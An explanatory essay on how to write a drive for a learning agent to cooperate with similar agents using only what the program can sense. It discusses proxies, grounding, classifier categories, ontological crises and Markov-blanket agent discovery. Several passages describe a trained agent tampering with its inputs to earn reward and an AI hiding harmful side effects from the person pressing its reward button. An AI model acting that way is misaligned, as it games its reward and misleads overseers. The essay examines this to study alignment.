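# Specifying a drive to cooperate with similar agents in terms of what a program can sense

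## What would it mean to build in a drive to cooperate with similar agents?

A drive to cooperate with similar agents is a built-in term in a program's scoring code that raises the score when the program cooperates with agents like itself. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a delivery robot, a trading program or an animal. The idea belongs mainly to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It borrows from game theory, which analyses choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from evolutionary biology, since many animals treat their own kind differently from everything else. The drive is easy to state in English, but a designer has to write it as a calculation over numbers the program receives, and no sensor delivers a number for "agent", "similar" or "cooperate".

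Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, work the same streets and share one charger. Each has a camera, a radio that picks up short messages from nearby machines, a battery gauge, and counters that log how far its wheels have turned. B often arrives while A is charging. A can unplug at half charge and back away, or stay until its battery is full, and B has the same choice when A arrives second. Their owner wants to add a rule to both robots' code that they should give way to robots like themselves.

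### What the program has to work with

Formal work on such programs starts from a simple model. In the version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), time runs in steps. At each step the program sends out an action a and receives an observation o, and its record is the list of everything so far, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). For robot A, the record is a long log of motor commands, camera frames, radio messages, gauge readings and wheel counts. The program receives no other information about B or the charger. Similarly, *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in general an agent gets only observations and rewards, and has no access to the environment's state, meaning the facts that determine how the environment will respond to the next action.

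The rewards come from a reward function, the code that scores what happens to a learning program. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the program adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score, so the reward function shapes what the program comes to pursue. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* shows how much this usually very small piece of code matters, using the example of a program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's player of board games. If the program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training makes it better at winning. If the signs are swapped, it becomes just as good at losing, which amounts to mastering a different game. A drive can be built into a reward function or into a utility function, which is closely related. A utility function assigns a number to possible records, and the program uses those numbers directly when it compares actions.

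The word "drive" comes from psychology. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe Clark Hull's theory that hunger and thirst are bodily deficits and that whatever reduces a deficit acts as a reward. Engineers often copy this scheme by monitoring a variable such as power level or temperature and giving a reward when the deficit shrinks. Robot A could have a battery drive of this sort, a line of code that adds to the score whenever the gauge rises from a low reading.

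Singh and colleagues also distinguish primary rewards, which the agent has from the start of its life, from secondary rewards, which become rewarding by predicting primary ones. A drive differs from a habit in much the same way. If A comes to favour the street that leads to the charger, that learned preference would probably fade if someone deleted the battery term and continued training. A cooperative drive would be a primary reward, so giving way would raise A's score even if it had never led to anything else A's code rewards.

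### Sensor data, internal signals and world states

The battery drive is easy to write because a gauge already measures the quantity the drive depends on. To write a rule about cooperation, the designer first has to decide what kind of quantity each word refers to.

Sensor-level observables are quantities the program can compute from its own record of inputs and actions, such as the latest gauge reading or the number of radio messages in the past minute. Internal signals are quantities inside the program that its reward function can read, such as an activation in the network that processes camera frames, or the output of a predictor that estimates whether B is near. A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, notes that textbook reward functions rarely use internal signals and depend instead on outward behaviour or the state of the world. Curiosity rewards, which a program receives for encountering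 something new to it, are among the exceptions. World states are facts about the world outside the program, whether or not its inputs reveal them, such as the fact that B is standing at the kerb with a flat battery or that B runs the same software as A.

A drive is "specified in terms of sensor-level observables" if there is a procedure that takes any finite record h as its only input and computes, in finitely many steps, the amount D(h) that the drive adds to the score. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) uses a reward function of this form, which takes the history, the latest action and the observation that follows.

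The condition about finitely many steps rules out some utility functions that are allowed in theoretical work. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows an idealised agent a very wide class of utility functions over entire histories, including endless ones. Some of these functions are only weakly computable, meaning that a machine can approach the true value from below with rising estimates but can never tell how far it still has to go. Such functions are mathematically legitimate, but a robot that has to score each second before the next one can't use them.

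The other condition, "and nothing else", means that D gives two situations the same score if they leave the same record. Suppose B pulls up to the charger, sends its radio greeting and waits. In a second case, someone wheels up an empty shell of the same make, with a transmitter inside that sends the same greeting. If A's camera frames and radio log are identical in both cases, A earns the same bonus, however D is written. The records would differ only if A took a further sensor reading that distinguished the shell from B, or did something to which the shell responded differently.

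Internal signals complicate the definition a little. An activation in A's network is a product of the record, A's starting code and any random numbers it drew, so in a broad sense a rule over internal signals is also a rule over the record. Hibbard works this out for a design in which the program infers a model of its environment from the record and then computes utility from variables in that model. For two standard kinds of model, and given a matching step that always halts, Hibbard proves that the resulting utility is a finitely computable function of h. In the worked example, the score depends on a variable r that the program never observes directly. The program uses r′, its model's counterpart of r, and Hibbard notes that the formula refers to r′ and not to the thing in the environment.

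So the design targets a world state through an internal signal. We should still distinguish internal signals from sensor formulas, because they require different work from the designer. The designer can write a formula over the gauge before switching the robot on. But the variable r′ exists only after the program has learned, so the designer must supply in advance a description that will identify it.

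### When giving way costs something

A drive to cooperate only earns its keep where cooperation has a price. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. For the robots, let cooperating mean unplugging at half charge when the other is waiting, and let defecting mean staying until full. The payoffs count extra deliveries per day, A's first:

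| | B gives way | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A stays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B gives way, A gets 5 by staying and 3 by giving way. If B stays, A gets 1 by staying and nothing by giving way. Staying is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The players don't have to be selfish for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that players who rationally pursue any goals at all can each have less success than if they had not pursued them rationally. If A's code counted only parcels for the hospital and B's only parcels for the school, the same table would lead to the same result.

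Cooperation can still earn A more deliveries if the robots meet repeatedly. Suppose they meet every day, and B gives way until the first time A refuses, then never again. Let δ be the chance that they meet again the next day. If A always gives way, it can expect 3/(1 − δ) deliveries in total. If it always stays, it gets 5 on the first day and 1 a day from then on, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Giving way yields more when δ is above one half. A program that learns only from its deliveries could therefore learn to give way to B, and it could unlearn this if the owner started moving robots between districts every evening, since A and B would then be less likely to meet again.

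A drive instead changes A's score, by adding a bonus b each time A gives way to a robot like itself. If B gives way, A now scores 3 + b for giving way and 5 for staying. If B stays, A scores b for giving way and 1 for staying. Any b above 2 therefore makes giving way the better choice whatever B does, even if the two will never meet again. The bonus changes only what A's training rewards; the deliveries themselves are the same as before.

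But code has to decide when to award b, and the arithmetic that makes the drive look so effective assumes a detector with no errors. If the detector misses a real fellow robot (a false negative), A gets no bonus, so the original table applies and A stays plugged in. If it mistakes a passing wheelie bin for a robot (a false positive), A gets b for giving up half a charge, even though no other robot benefits.

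One reason to want such a drive is that interacting AI agents now often run on the same model family, or even the same system, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and eight defected essentially every time when given no information about the other player. (The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, which have the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0.) The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, so defection was the textbook answer, not a malfunction. But it leaves two near-identical systems with 1 point each. A drive to cooperate could change that even in a single round, because it doesn't depend on later rounds to reward cooperation. There is a precedent of sorts in people, whose innate social drives lead at least some of the time to compassion and norm-following. *Notes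 on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes those drives as a starting point for reward functions in machines.

### "Give way to robots like you"

The owner's rule still has to become code, and each of its terms turns out to lack a reading.

Even "robot" is hard to define in terms of what A can sense. The owner uses the word to mean a machine with its own sensors and controls. A's camera supplies a grid of pixel values, from which a trained classifier can produce a score for "robot in frame", and A's radio supplies evidence that something transmitted. A robot under a rain cover with a dead radio fits the owner's meaning but may not register on either instrument. A life-size picture of a robot in an advertisement for the delivery company may also get a high score from the classifier.

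"Like you" is harder to specify, because the owner has probably not settled what it means. It could mean having the same make, the same software or the same goals, or making the same choice in the same situation. These don't always go together. Two robots of the same make can have opposite instructions from different customers, and two robots with quite different bodies can run identical code. A could infer B's make from a serial number sent over the radio, but little else. A's record contains its own past actions, so A could compare B's movements with its own, but the record doesn't include B's inputs or calculations.

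Kundu and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when their first prompt told each model only that it was X% similar to its opponent. The models' written reasoning showed at least three incompatible readings: a general likeness in style or values, a chance that the two answers correlate, and a chance that both players draw their answers from the same distribution. These readings imply different decisions, so the researchers dropped the wording and specified similarity in how the two agents reason about the choice. A reward function can't interpret a vague word as a language model can, so someone has to define similarity before the function can compute anything.

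The remaining term to specify is "give way". The gauge and the wheel counters can establish that A left the charger at half charge and reversed two metres. But the owner wants B to get the charger, and the readings don't establish that it did. A may have reversed into the only approach lane, or B may have driven off a minute earlier. Futurism describes two real delivery robots that came face to face near a plaza in Hollywood and stopped. Wheel counters at zero on both machines would be equally consistent with each robot giving way to the other, each blocking the other, or a software fault.

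Suppose the owner still writes a rule that gives a reward of b if the radio has received a message with the fleet's prefix in the last ten seconds, the gauge reads between 45% and 55%, and the wheel counters show two metres of reverse. The program can check each condition from its sensors, and the calculation always halts, but none of the conditions refers to a robot, a similarity between robots or a courteous act.

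The owner could instead leave the original words in place and rely on the program to learn what they refer to, but the program might then be unable to evaluate the rule. Hibbard concedes that a specification may match nothing in the model the program learns, in which case the program fails or keeps searching, and that it may also match several things at once. Even a good detector may cover only some instances of a concept. *Reward Function Design* notes that evolution could equip a brain to detect a large spider in the field of view, but that there is no comparably direct way to detect one that is nearby and out of sight. The same problem arises for A when B is waiting round the corner with its radio off.

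The ten-second formula avoids that danger but runs into the other one, because the program can evaluate the formula but it measures the wrong thing. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds sensible and the second terrible, yet in practice they are the same code, since the penalty can only trigger on lies that something detects. The robot formula has the same defect, since it rewards reversing off the charger at half charge shortly after a certain kind of radio message. Training will push A towards whatever earns that reward, which could include arranging for the message to arrive. That would be a form of tampering, which means changing the inputs so that the rule gives a good score while the world does not improve.

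Alignment researchers call connecting a concept to signals that the reward function can read "grounding". A "proxy" is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the designer cares about. The owner who could not ground "like you" and used a radio prefix instead has swapped the first danger for the second. The swap is easy to miss because the robot that used to halt with an error now runs all day and reports a high score.

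## What goes wrong when the rule uses terms the program cannot evaluate?

A rule that the program can't evaluate has no effect until someone defines its terms. Suppose the owner's programmer writes the drive as one line of code: `if similar_agent(B) and gave_way(A, B), add b to the score`. The programmer has to supply a procedure for each name that returns yes or no, by writing one, training one or reusing one the program already contains. A then earns its bonus whenever both procedures return yes, and the English meaning of the names doesn't affect the score.

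"Cooperate with agents like yourself" can therefore describe many drives, and whoever supplies the procedure picks one, often without noticing. The choice may rest on what the designer takes to be the obvious meaning of the words, on a classifier trained from examples, or on an unstated assumption in the code. Researchers' proposals for machines that love people or are kind to them show how each of these happens.

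### Suggestive names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked programmers' long-standing habit of naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage quoted at length in Mitchell's (2021) *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a researcher calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so takes for granted what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

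Renaming the terms in the same way turns the owner's rule into "if G0034(B) and G0035(A, B), add b." A reader has to look up G0034, and finds that it checks for the fleet's radio prefix. Few readers would conclude that A has a drive to cooperate with its own kind, although A behaves as it did under the old names.

Mitchell thinks that such names, even when meant as shorthand, mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems. Mitchell adds that researchers name tests in the same hopeful way. Programs overtook human scores on benchmarks named after reading comprehension and language understanding, partly by picking up statistical shortcuts. Mitchell's 2021 view of what AI can do is out of date, but the point about names doesn't depend on it. If the owner logs bonuses under the heading "cooperative acts", the figure will rise just as much when the robots have only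 learned to reverse after a radio message.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered an explanation of why competent people miss this in a 2008 post, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries out the lever that controls the effect, and takes it home, believing his own ship can now do the same. The word "apple" is such a lever. In a human reader it sets off a lot of mental machinery for recognising, holding and eating apples. Early AI programs stored statements such as "apple is-a fruit" without that machinery. People notice what varies, Yudkowsky argues, so they notice the words and overlook the machinery, which is always running in everyone they talk to. Two programmers who discuss "robots like ours" understand each other at once, and may not notice that the code contains only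 the phrase.

The post applies the same reasoning to the idea of raising an AI kindly, as parents raise a child. Children respond to kindness because evolution built the response into them, and a response that depends on circumstances takes more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs fur, cold sensors and the wiring to connect them. So an owner who hopes that A will learn courtesy from a courteous fleet still has to supply a mechanism that turns the fleet's courtesy into A's own, and training on deliveries would supply only a habit.

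Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, proposes to score the morality of an action by its effect on other individuals' goals, such as survival, efficiency and community. Although the paper quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's warning that computers' tokens "only mean what we say they do", it has no procedure for finding individuals in sensor data or for measuring how far an action advanced their goals. Robot A therefore could not compute the score.

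### Love and kindness

Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, is much more open about what the proposal leaves out. Prinzing wants to give an AI the final goal of loving humanity, to avoid "perverse instantiations", in which a machine satisfies the wording of a goal but not its intent. For example, a machine told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in everyone's brain. Prinzing sets aside "concept learning puzzles", which include defining happiness and translating the definition into the functions and operators of a programming language, and assumes that someone has already solved them.

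Prinzing makes "love" more precise by specifying that the AI should show the love found between close friends and family, together with the selfless kind that responds to need. In psychological studies, people repeatedly name trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central features of love, and they treat investment in the other's well-being, for the other's own sake, as essential. This detail helps a human reader much more than a program, because "well-being" and "for the other's own sake" are no easier to detect with a sensor than "love".

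Prinzing leaves the harder questions to the AI, suggesting that it might discover for itself who counts as a person. Prinzing also expects the AI's understanding of love to deepen as it becomes more capable, with real loving relationships as fallible examples. But this works only if the AI's goal already refers to whatever people mean by "love". If the code instead scores the AI by the concept of love it has on its first day, the AI may later learn that people mean something richer, but it will have no reason to switch because its score still depends on the old concept. Leaving these questions to the AI therefore requires solving the puzzles that Prinzing set aside.

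Prinzing also argues against the rival plan of telling the AI to find out what is morally right and do it. The AI would have to learn moral concepts from human discussion, and people disagree about those concepts at every level, whereas they largely agree about what love is. By that test, "similar" looks like a bad word to build a drive on, because Kundu and colleagues got incompatible readings of it.

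Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, writes an actual formula. Kindness here is a built-in motive to maximise another individual's reward. For the two robots, A would choose its action so as to maximise the expected value of

R_B(a_B | s_B),

where s_B is the situation B is in once A has acted, a_B is what B does next, and R_B is the reward function in B's code. Hewson accepts that the program can't count on knowing these things and has to estimate them. The estimates rest on two assumptions:

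R_B(a_B | s_B) ≈ R_A(a_B | s_B), with A imagining itself in B's place, and

π_B(s_B) ≈ π_A(s_B),

where π, the policy, is the rule that takes an agent from a situation to an action. In words, B wants what A would want in B's place, and B does what A would do there. With these substitutions, A has its own stand-in for both of B's unknown functions.

Hewson works this out for a language model in conversation, where the situation is the list of messages so far and an action is the next message. The model answers a person's opening prompt, then writes the person's next message itself, so the person contributes only the prompt. The program swaps the name labels in the transcript so that the model appears to have sent that message. The reward function adds a predicted human rating of the message to a term for the model's built-in motives, and training adjusts the model to raise the total.

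Suppose A's reward function counts only hospital parcels, B's counts only school parcels, and B is carrying both kinds. If A unplugs from the charger and lets B use it, B can deliver four more school parcels and one more hospital parcel. B's reward goes up by 4, but A calculates B's gain with its own reward function and gets 1. If B were carrying only school parcels, A would get 0 and would not count unplugging as kind.

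The formula is accurate when B's reward function and policy match A's. It assumes that they match without checking, so it is in effect a drive to benefit similar agents that treats every agent as similar. Hewson concedes that the assumption that others want the same things "will be far from the truth", and suggests learning the other agent's policy and reward function from its behavior. The assumption about policies may hold rather well for two copies of the same model, but the copies can still have opposite instructions, so the assumption about rewards would need a separate check.

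### Learning the category from examples

A designer can train a classifier instead of relying on intuition or assumptions. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2001 for a drive that he also called love. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. In *Magical Categories*, a second 2008 post, Yudkowsky uses this proposal as his main example of how such plans go wrong. He argues that a classifier trained on smiles might also accept tiny molecular smiley faces, and that a sufficiently powerful machine could fill the galaxy with them.

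Hibbard (2006) thought this absurd. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he points out that the machine in the story is intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet can't tell a smiley from a human face, though even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) agrees that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, but he distinguishes this from classifying them. Any program can tell two images apart by checking whether their pixels match. To classify them, the program has to decide whether they belong in the same category, and the images contain no information about where the designer wants the boundary.

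*Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story that Yudkowsky could not trace to a source and that may never have happened. Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies 100 new photographs without a mistake. In the Pentagon's own tests, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The post also shows how many categories a learner could settle on. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into yes and no. A vast number of these fit any realistic set of labelled examples.

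"Similar agent" has the same trouble in a form small enough to write out. Suppose the owner labels everything that passed the charger last month, and two categories fit all the labels:

| What A meets | Owner's label | "Same make as A" | "Same software as A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another fleet robot | yes | yes | yes |
| A rival firm's robot | no | no | no |
| A wheelie bin | no | no | no |
| A fleet robot sold to the rival and reprogrammed | none yet | yes | no |
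| A hired robot running the fleet's software | none yet | no | yes |

A thousand more examples of the first three sorts wouldn't help, and neither would a larger network.

The argument shows that greater intelligence alone can't be relied on to make a classifier draw the line where Hibbard would. This undermines Hibbard's reply, which infers that a machine able to see a difference will be rewarded according to it. But counting the categories that fit doesn't show that a learner will choose a bad one, because its design favours some categories over others, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A well-designed classifier might draw the line exactly where Hibbard would.

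By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. In his first email in the exchange (2006), Yudkowsky quotes the replacement from a 2004 paper, in which a machine keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, "reinforced by agreement from the currently recognized set of humans". Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions, which seems too harsh, since new labels could settle the cases in the last two rows of the table. But the new version is circular, because the machine relies on those it already counts as human to tell it who is human. If A learned to recognise fellow robots this way, a few impostors in the starting set could approve others.

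### Variables in the owner's model

If the programmer asks the owner to label the last two rows, the owner may well hesitate, and John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* helps explain why. Wentworth describes a person as an agent with a model of the world, whose values depend mostly on the model's latent variables, which the person infers rather than observes directly. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not the light reaching their eyes, and a smiling face may turn out to be a rictus grin rather than a sign of happiness. People also want these things to actually go well, not just to believe that they are going well.

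A person's values refer to variables in their model of the world, but the person wants results in the world itself, and the two may not match. For example, someone can sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model copies its mistakes, while a better model may contain nothing the person's values apply to. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model.

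"Robot like A" is a variable in the owner's model, so it may refer to something real, like "tree", or to nothing, like "ghost". Wentworth thinks "tree" refers to something because you can learn about other trees by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. "Same software" passes this test easily. If you have watched A brake for a dog, you know roughly how another robot with A's software will brake. "Same make" also passes, because you can learn about another robot's turning circle and battery life from A's. So the owner's phrase has, if anything, too many referents. The owner never needed to distinguish them while every robot that mattered came from one fleet.

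Asking the owner to rank outcomes wouldn't reliably separate them either. In one of the essay's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and the person doesn't notice that some of them contain an ongoing genocide. The AI concludes that the person mainly wants mass killings kept out of the news. An owner who ranks video clips from the charger can't see what software the robots are running, and could easily teach A to favour robots that look similar, whatever software they run.

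Even if the owner settles on a meaning, the program's model may change, and its goal may no longer have a clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a program that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the program switches to a model based on quantum physics, that model may contain no atoms, leaving the program unable to work out how good a state is.

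De Blanc suggests translating the new model into the old one. In the test case, an agent believes its corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. For each new location, a search procedure finds the mix of old locations that best preserves what each model predicts about moves and sensations. In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end corresponded almost perfectly to the old one, so the agent's goal carried over to the new model.

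The goal survived partly because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. The middle looks the same everywhere, and the translation was less exact there. It treated the new central location as about half the old second location and half the old third. If the goal had been to stand at the second location, the translated goal would have given full value to the new second location and about half to the centre, a preference nobody ever had.

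"Similar agent" could become unclear in the same way. Suppose A begins with a model in which each robot is one body with one program inside. Later it learns that a single server steers forty bodies, and that B's body runs the fleet's software in the morning and a rival's in the afternoon. It is then unclear whether B counts as similar to A all day or only in the morning, and whether the forty bodies count as forty similar agents or as one. A translation that preserves predictions would produce an answer, perhaps half a bonus for B, but the owner never chose it. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and impractical to compute for large models.

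Defining the goal over the program's inputs would avoid the crisis, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the inputs are only a proxy, and an agent may try to manipulate them. The radio-prefix rule would still apply however A's model changed, but it has both of these problems.

### Giving the word to a language model

Most of these arguments were made before any program could use a word like "similar" competently. Language models now can, so the owner might keep the rule in English. The owner would give a model a description of each meeting at the charger and award b whenever the model answers that A gave way to a robot like A.

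This is a strong reply, and it answers several of the earlier complaints. The rule now yields an answer. The word comes with working machinery, which *Detached Lever Fallacy* always allowed that a silicon machine could have. A current model would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person, so Hibbard's confidence in future recognition looks well justified. The model could also recognise a robot under a rain cover from a decent description. Given the last two rows of the table, it could explain how each robot resembles A and ask the owner which resemblance matters. That last ability may be the most useful, because it shows the owner the hidden choice before the robots act on it.

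Using a word competently includes recognizing that it has several meanings, but the program's owner still has to decide which meaning should earn a bonus. Fluency also doesn't give the program facts about the other agent. Hewson's program is a language model that can write a plausible next message for the other person, but it scores that message with its own reward function.

An AI can also understand a word without having a goal that depends on its meaning. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* raised much the same objection, that an advanced AI will surely know what people mean by their words. The response was that the AI also has to do what they mean. An AI trained to maximise how often someone presses a button may know exactly what that person wants from a fusion generator, and still hand over a design with side effects that the person discovers only after pressing the button. Similarly,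 A might understand "a robot like you" as well as the judging model does, but its training rewards it when the judge says yes.

The judge's "yes" depends on a learned concept that responds to text, so the judge can't distinguish B from the empty shell if both fit the same description. It may also give different verdicts on the same robot when one description says "runs your software" and another says "sends your fleet's greeting". When the description draws on radio messages, B's owner writes part of it. If the fleet's operator installs a newer model as the judge, the line between similar and dissimilar may move while the English rule stays the same. No one reading the rule would notice the change.

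McDermott's renaming test can be adapted here as two trials. The first changes the robot's description but not the robot, and the second changes the robot but not its description. If the verdict changes only in the first trial, the drive is following the description. Researchers have tried something close to the first trial by giving language models similarity scores that measure nothing.

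## Can a program pick out agents, and similar ones, from raw data?

A designer could also look for agents in numerical data instead of words. Suppose the city logs everything it can measure around the charger once a second, in a table of 200 unlabelled columns that include B's battery level, the air temperature and the angle of a wheelie bin's lid. Anyone who labels column 17 "robot B's battery" has already assumed that there is a robot B and that column 17 belongs to it. In December 2025, Zarncke, a software engineer who runs a German alignment nonprofit, proposed a method meant to avoid such labels. The method, Unsupervised Agent Discovery, uses a statistical test to find the boundary between a thing and the rest of the world.

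### Boundaries in the data

The test looks for a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. Once you know everything B's sensors picked up and everything its motors and radio did, the weather tells you nothing more about B's route plan, and the route plan tells you nothing more about the weather. B's sensors, motors and radio are its blanket. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the condition as

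p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b),

where z stands for the internal variables, b for the blanket and s for everything else. In words, given the blanket, the inside and the outside are independent.

To find a blanket, a program looks for places where the statistical links are thin. It usually measures a link by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Two fair coins that always land the same way share one bit, and two unrelated coins share none. Hallgren, in *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, works through a toy cell with three variables for its inner chemistry, two for its membrane and three for the signals outside. The inner variables share about 2 bits with one another and nothing with the outer ones. An algorithm then looks for the split that cuts the fewest bits. On the example's figures, splitting the membrane from the outside cuts 2.0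 bits and splitting the chemistry from the membrane cuts 2.4, so the cell ends at its membrane. (Hallgren's own totals are 1.8 and 2.2, because each sum skips a link of 0.2 bits.)

Hallgren calls finding a Markov blanket and finding the minimum cut the same problem, which seems too strong. Adding up the links between pairs of variables can miss a dependence that appears only when several variables are considered together. For example, if B turns left exactly when two independent traffic lights match, seeing only one of the lights doesn't help predict B's turn.

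Zarncke's method groups the columns first and tests for a blanket afterwards. It also allows a small leak, ε, because real boundaries are never perfectly tight. The steps are as follows:

1. Drop the columns that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, so that columns with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test each cluster for a blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state and the next state of the outside world should be independent, except for a leak of at most ε. If the clusters fail, lower N and go back to step 2.
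4. In each cluster that passes, label every variable as sensory (an input), active (an output) or internal. Everything else counts as external.

### What the method miscounts

Zarncke ran the method on simulated data from a few simple controllers in a shared environment. Variables that rarely changed ended up with the wrong label, so Zarncke rewrote the controllers to change state more often. An observer can't rewrite the agents on a real street, so B's collision alarm, which goes off perhaps twice a year, would probably be left out of the analysis or classified as outside B.

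The algorithm also merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. Their variables depend on one another, so a strict test finds no boundary between them. For example, A and B share a charger, and if each changes its plans when the other arrives, the algorithm may identify them as a single agent.

Agents that did exactly the same thing were also detected as a single agent. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels in different places that all respond to the sun in the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but later accepted it.

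This last miscount matters most for a rule about similar agents. The rule needs two parties, one to give way and one to benefit, but the method finds only one when the two are perfectly alike. More data might help with the collision alarm, but it won't help here, because the extra rows are identical too. A person can count the panels by looking at where they stand, but that relies on already knowing that separate bodies are usually separate things, and the method was meant to work without such knowledge. The problem is limited, though, because A and B can run the same code and still behave differently, since they are usually on different streets with different parcels. They would merge only if they also received the same inputs, as copies of one program in a data centre often might.

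Even a correct boundary doesn't mark out an agent, since things without goals, such as a fuse or a wheelie bin, also have boundaries. Beck and Ramstead point out that a blanket shows only that a system can be split into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". Their algorithm lets the boundary move by relabelling each element over time as inside, boundary or environment. This improves on fixed clusters, because robots move and swap batteries. In simulations, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a cell.

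A also doesn't have all 200 columns. Its record contains pictures of B and messages from B, but not B's route plan. If A ran the algorithm on this record, it would find clusters among its own inputs. Zarncke concedes that the method fails without enough detail about the insides of the agents, and that a hidden common cause can put the boundary in the wrong place. Zarncke also says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. The work continues, and the Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page lists it as a 2026 project.

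### An index for cooperation

Zarncke also proposed a number for deciding when cooperation between two discovered agents is worthwhile, the cooperativity index:

κ = b · p · ρ / c.

Here b is the benefit to one agent for each bit it learns about the other's action, and c is the cost to the other for each bit it discloses. The symbol p is the probability that the cooperative act reaches the first agent's sensors, and ρ is relatedness, the mutual information that remains between the two agents once the algorithm has separated them. The formula favours cooperation when κ is above 1. It generalises Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to work out when helping a relative is worthwhile.

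Suppose B can broadcast when it will reach the charger. Each bit saves A 6 minutes and takes 1.5 minutes of B's time, the message gets through 80% of the time, and ρ is 0.4. Then κ = 6 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.5 = 1.28, so B should broadcast. If the message gets through only 60% of the time, κ falls to 0.96 and B should not broadcast.

Zarncke has not implemented the index, and the example shows that an implementation would have to fix a problem with units. If a programmer measures mutual information in nats, the default in some software, instead of bits, b and c change by the same factor, which cancels out, but ρ drops from 0.4 to about 0.28. The first κ is then 0.89, and the advice reverses although nothing about the robots has changed. To prevent this, ρ would have to be rescaled to a pure fraction, like the relatedness in Hamilton's rule. The index also doesn't separate different sorts of relatedness.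 By Zarncke's account, ρ picks up similar algorithms but also shared conventions and common outside influences, so two quite different robots that both shelter from the rain would count as related.

### Testing for agents by experiment

Zarncke's program only watches, whereas people often test whether something is an agent by prodding it to see whether it moves away. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this test by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at blocking the water, but it isn't an agent because it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

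In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. The experimenters then lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The mouse's two probabilities of getting the cheese swap, so a mouse that wants cheese starts going left.

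To capture this, the researchers add "mechanism" variables to the model for how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be and what decision rule the mouse follows. If changing the cheese mechanism changes the mouse's rule, the algorithm draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the rule. It then uses the pattern of arrows to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

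An experiment of this kind could expose the empty shell that sends B's greeting. The owner could halve the charger's power and see whether B starts going elsewhere, while the shell would go on greeting as before. But the owner needs control over the charger, B has to find out about the change, and the test counts only what B does after it has finished learning. Kenton and colleagues see the most promise where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. A could run a few crude trials on the street, such as blocking B's usual lane, but repeatedly obstructing other robots to see whether they are agents would itself be uncooperative.

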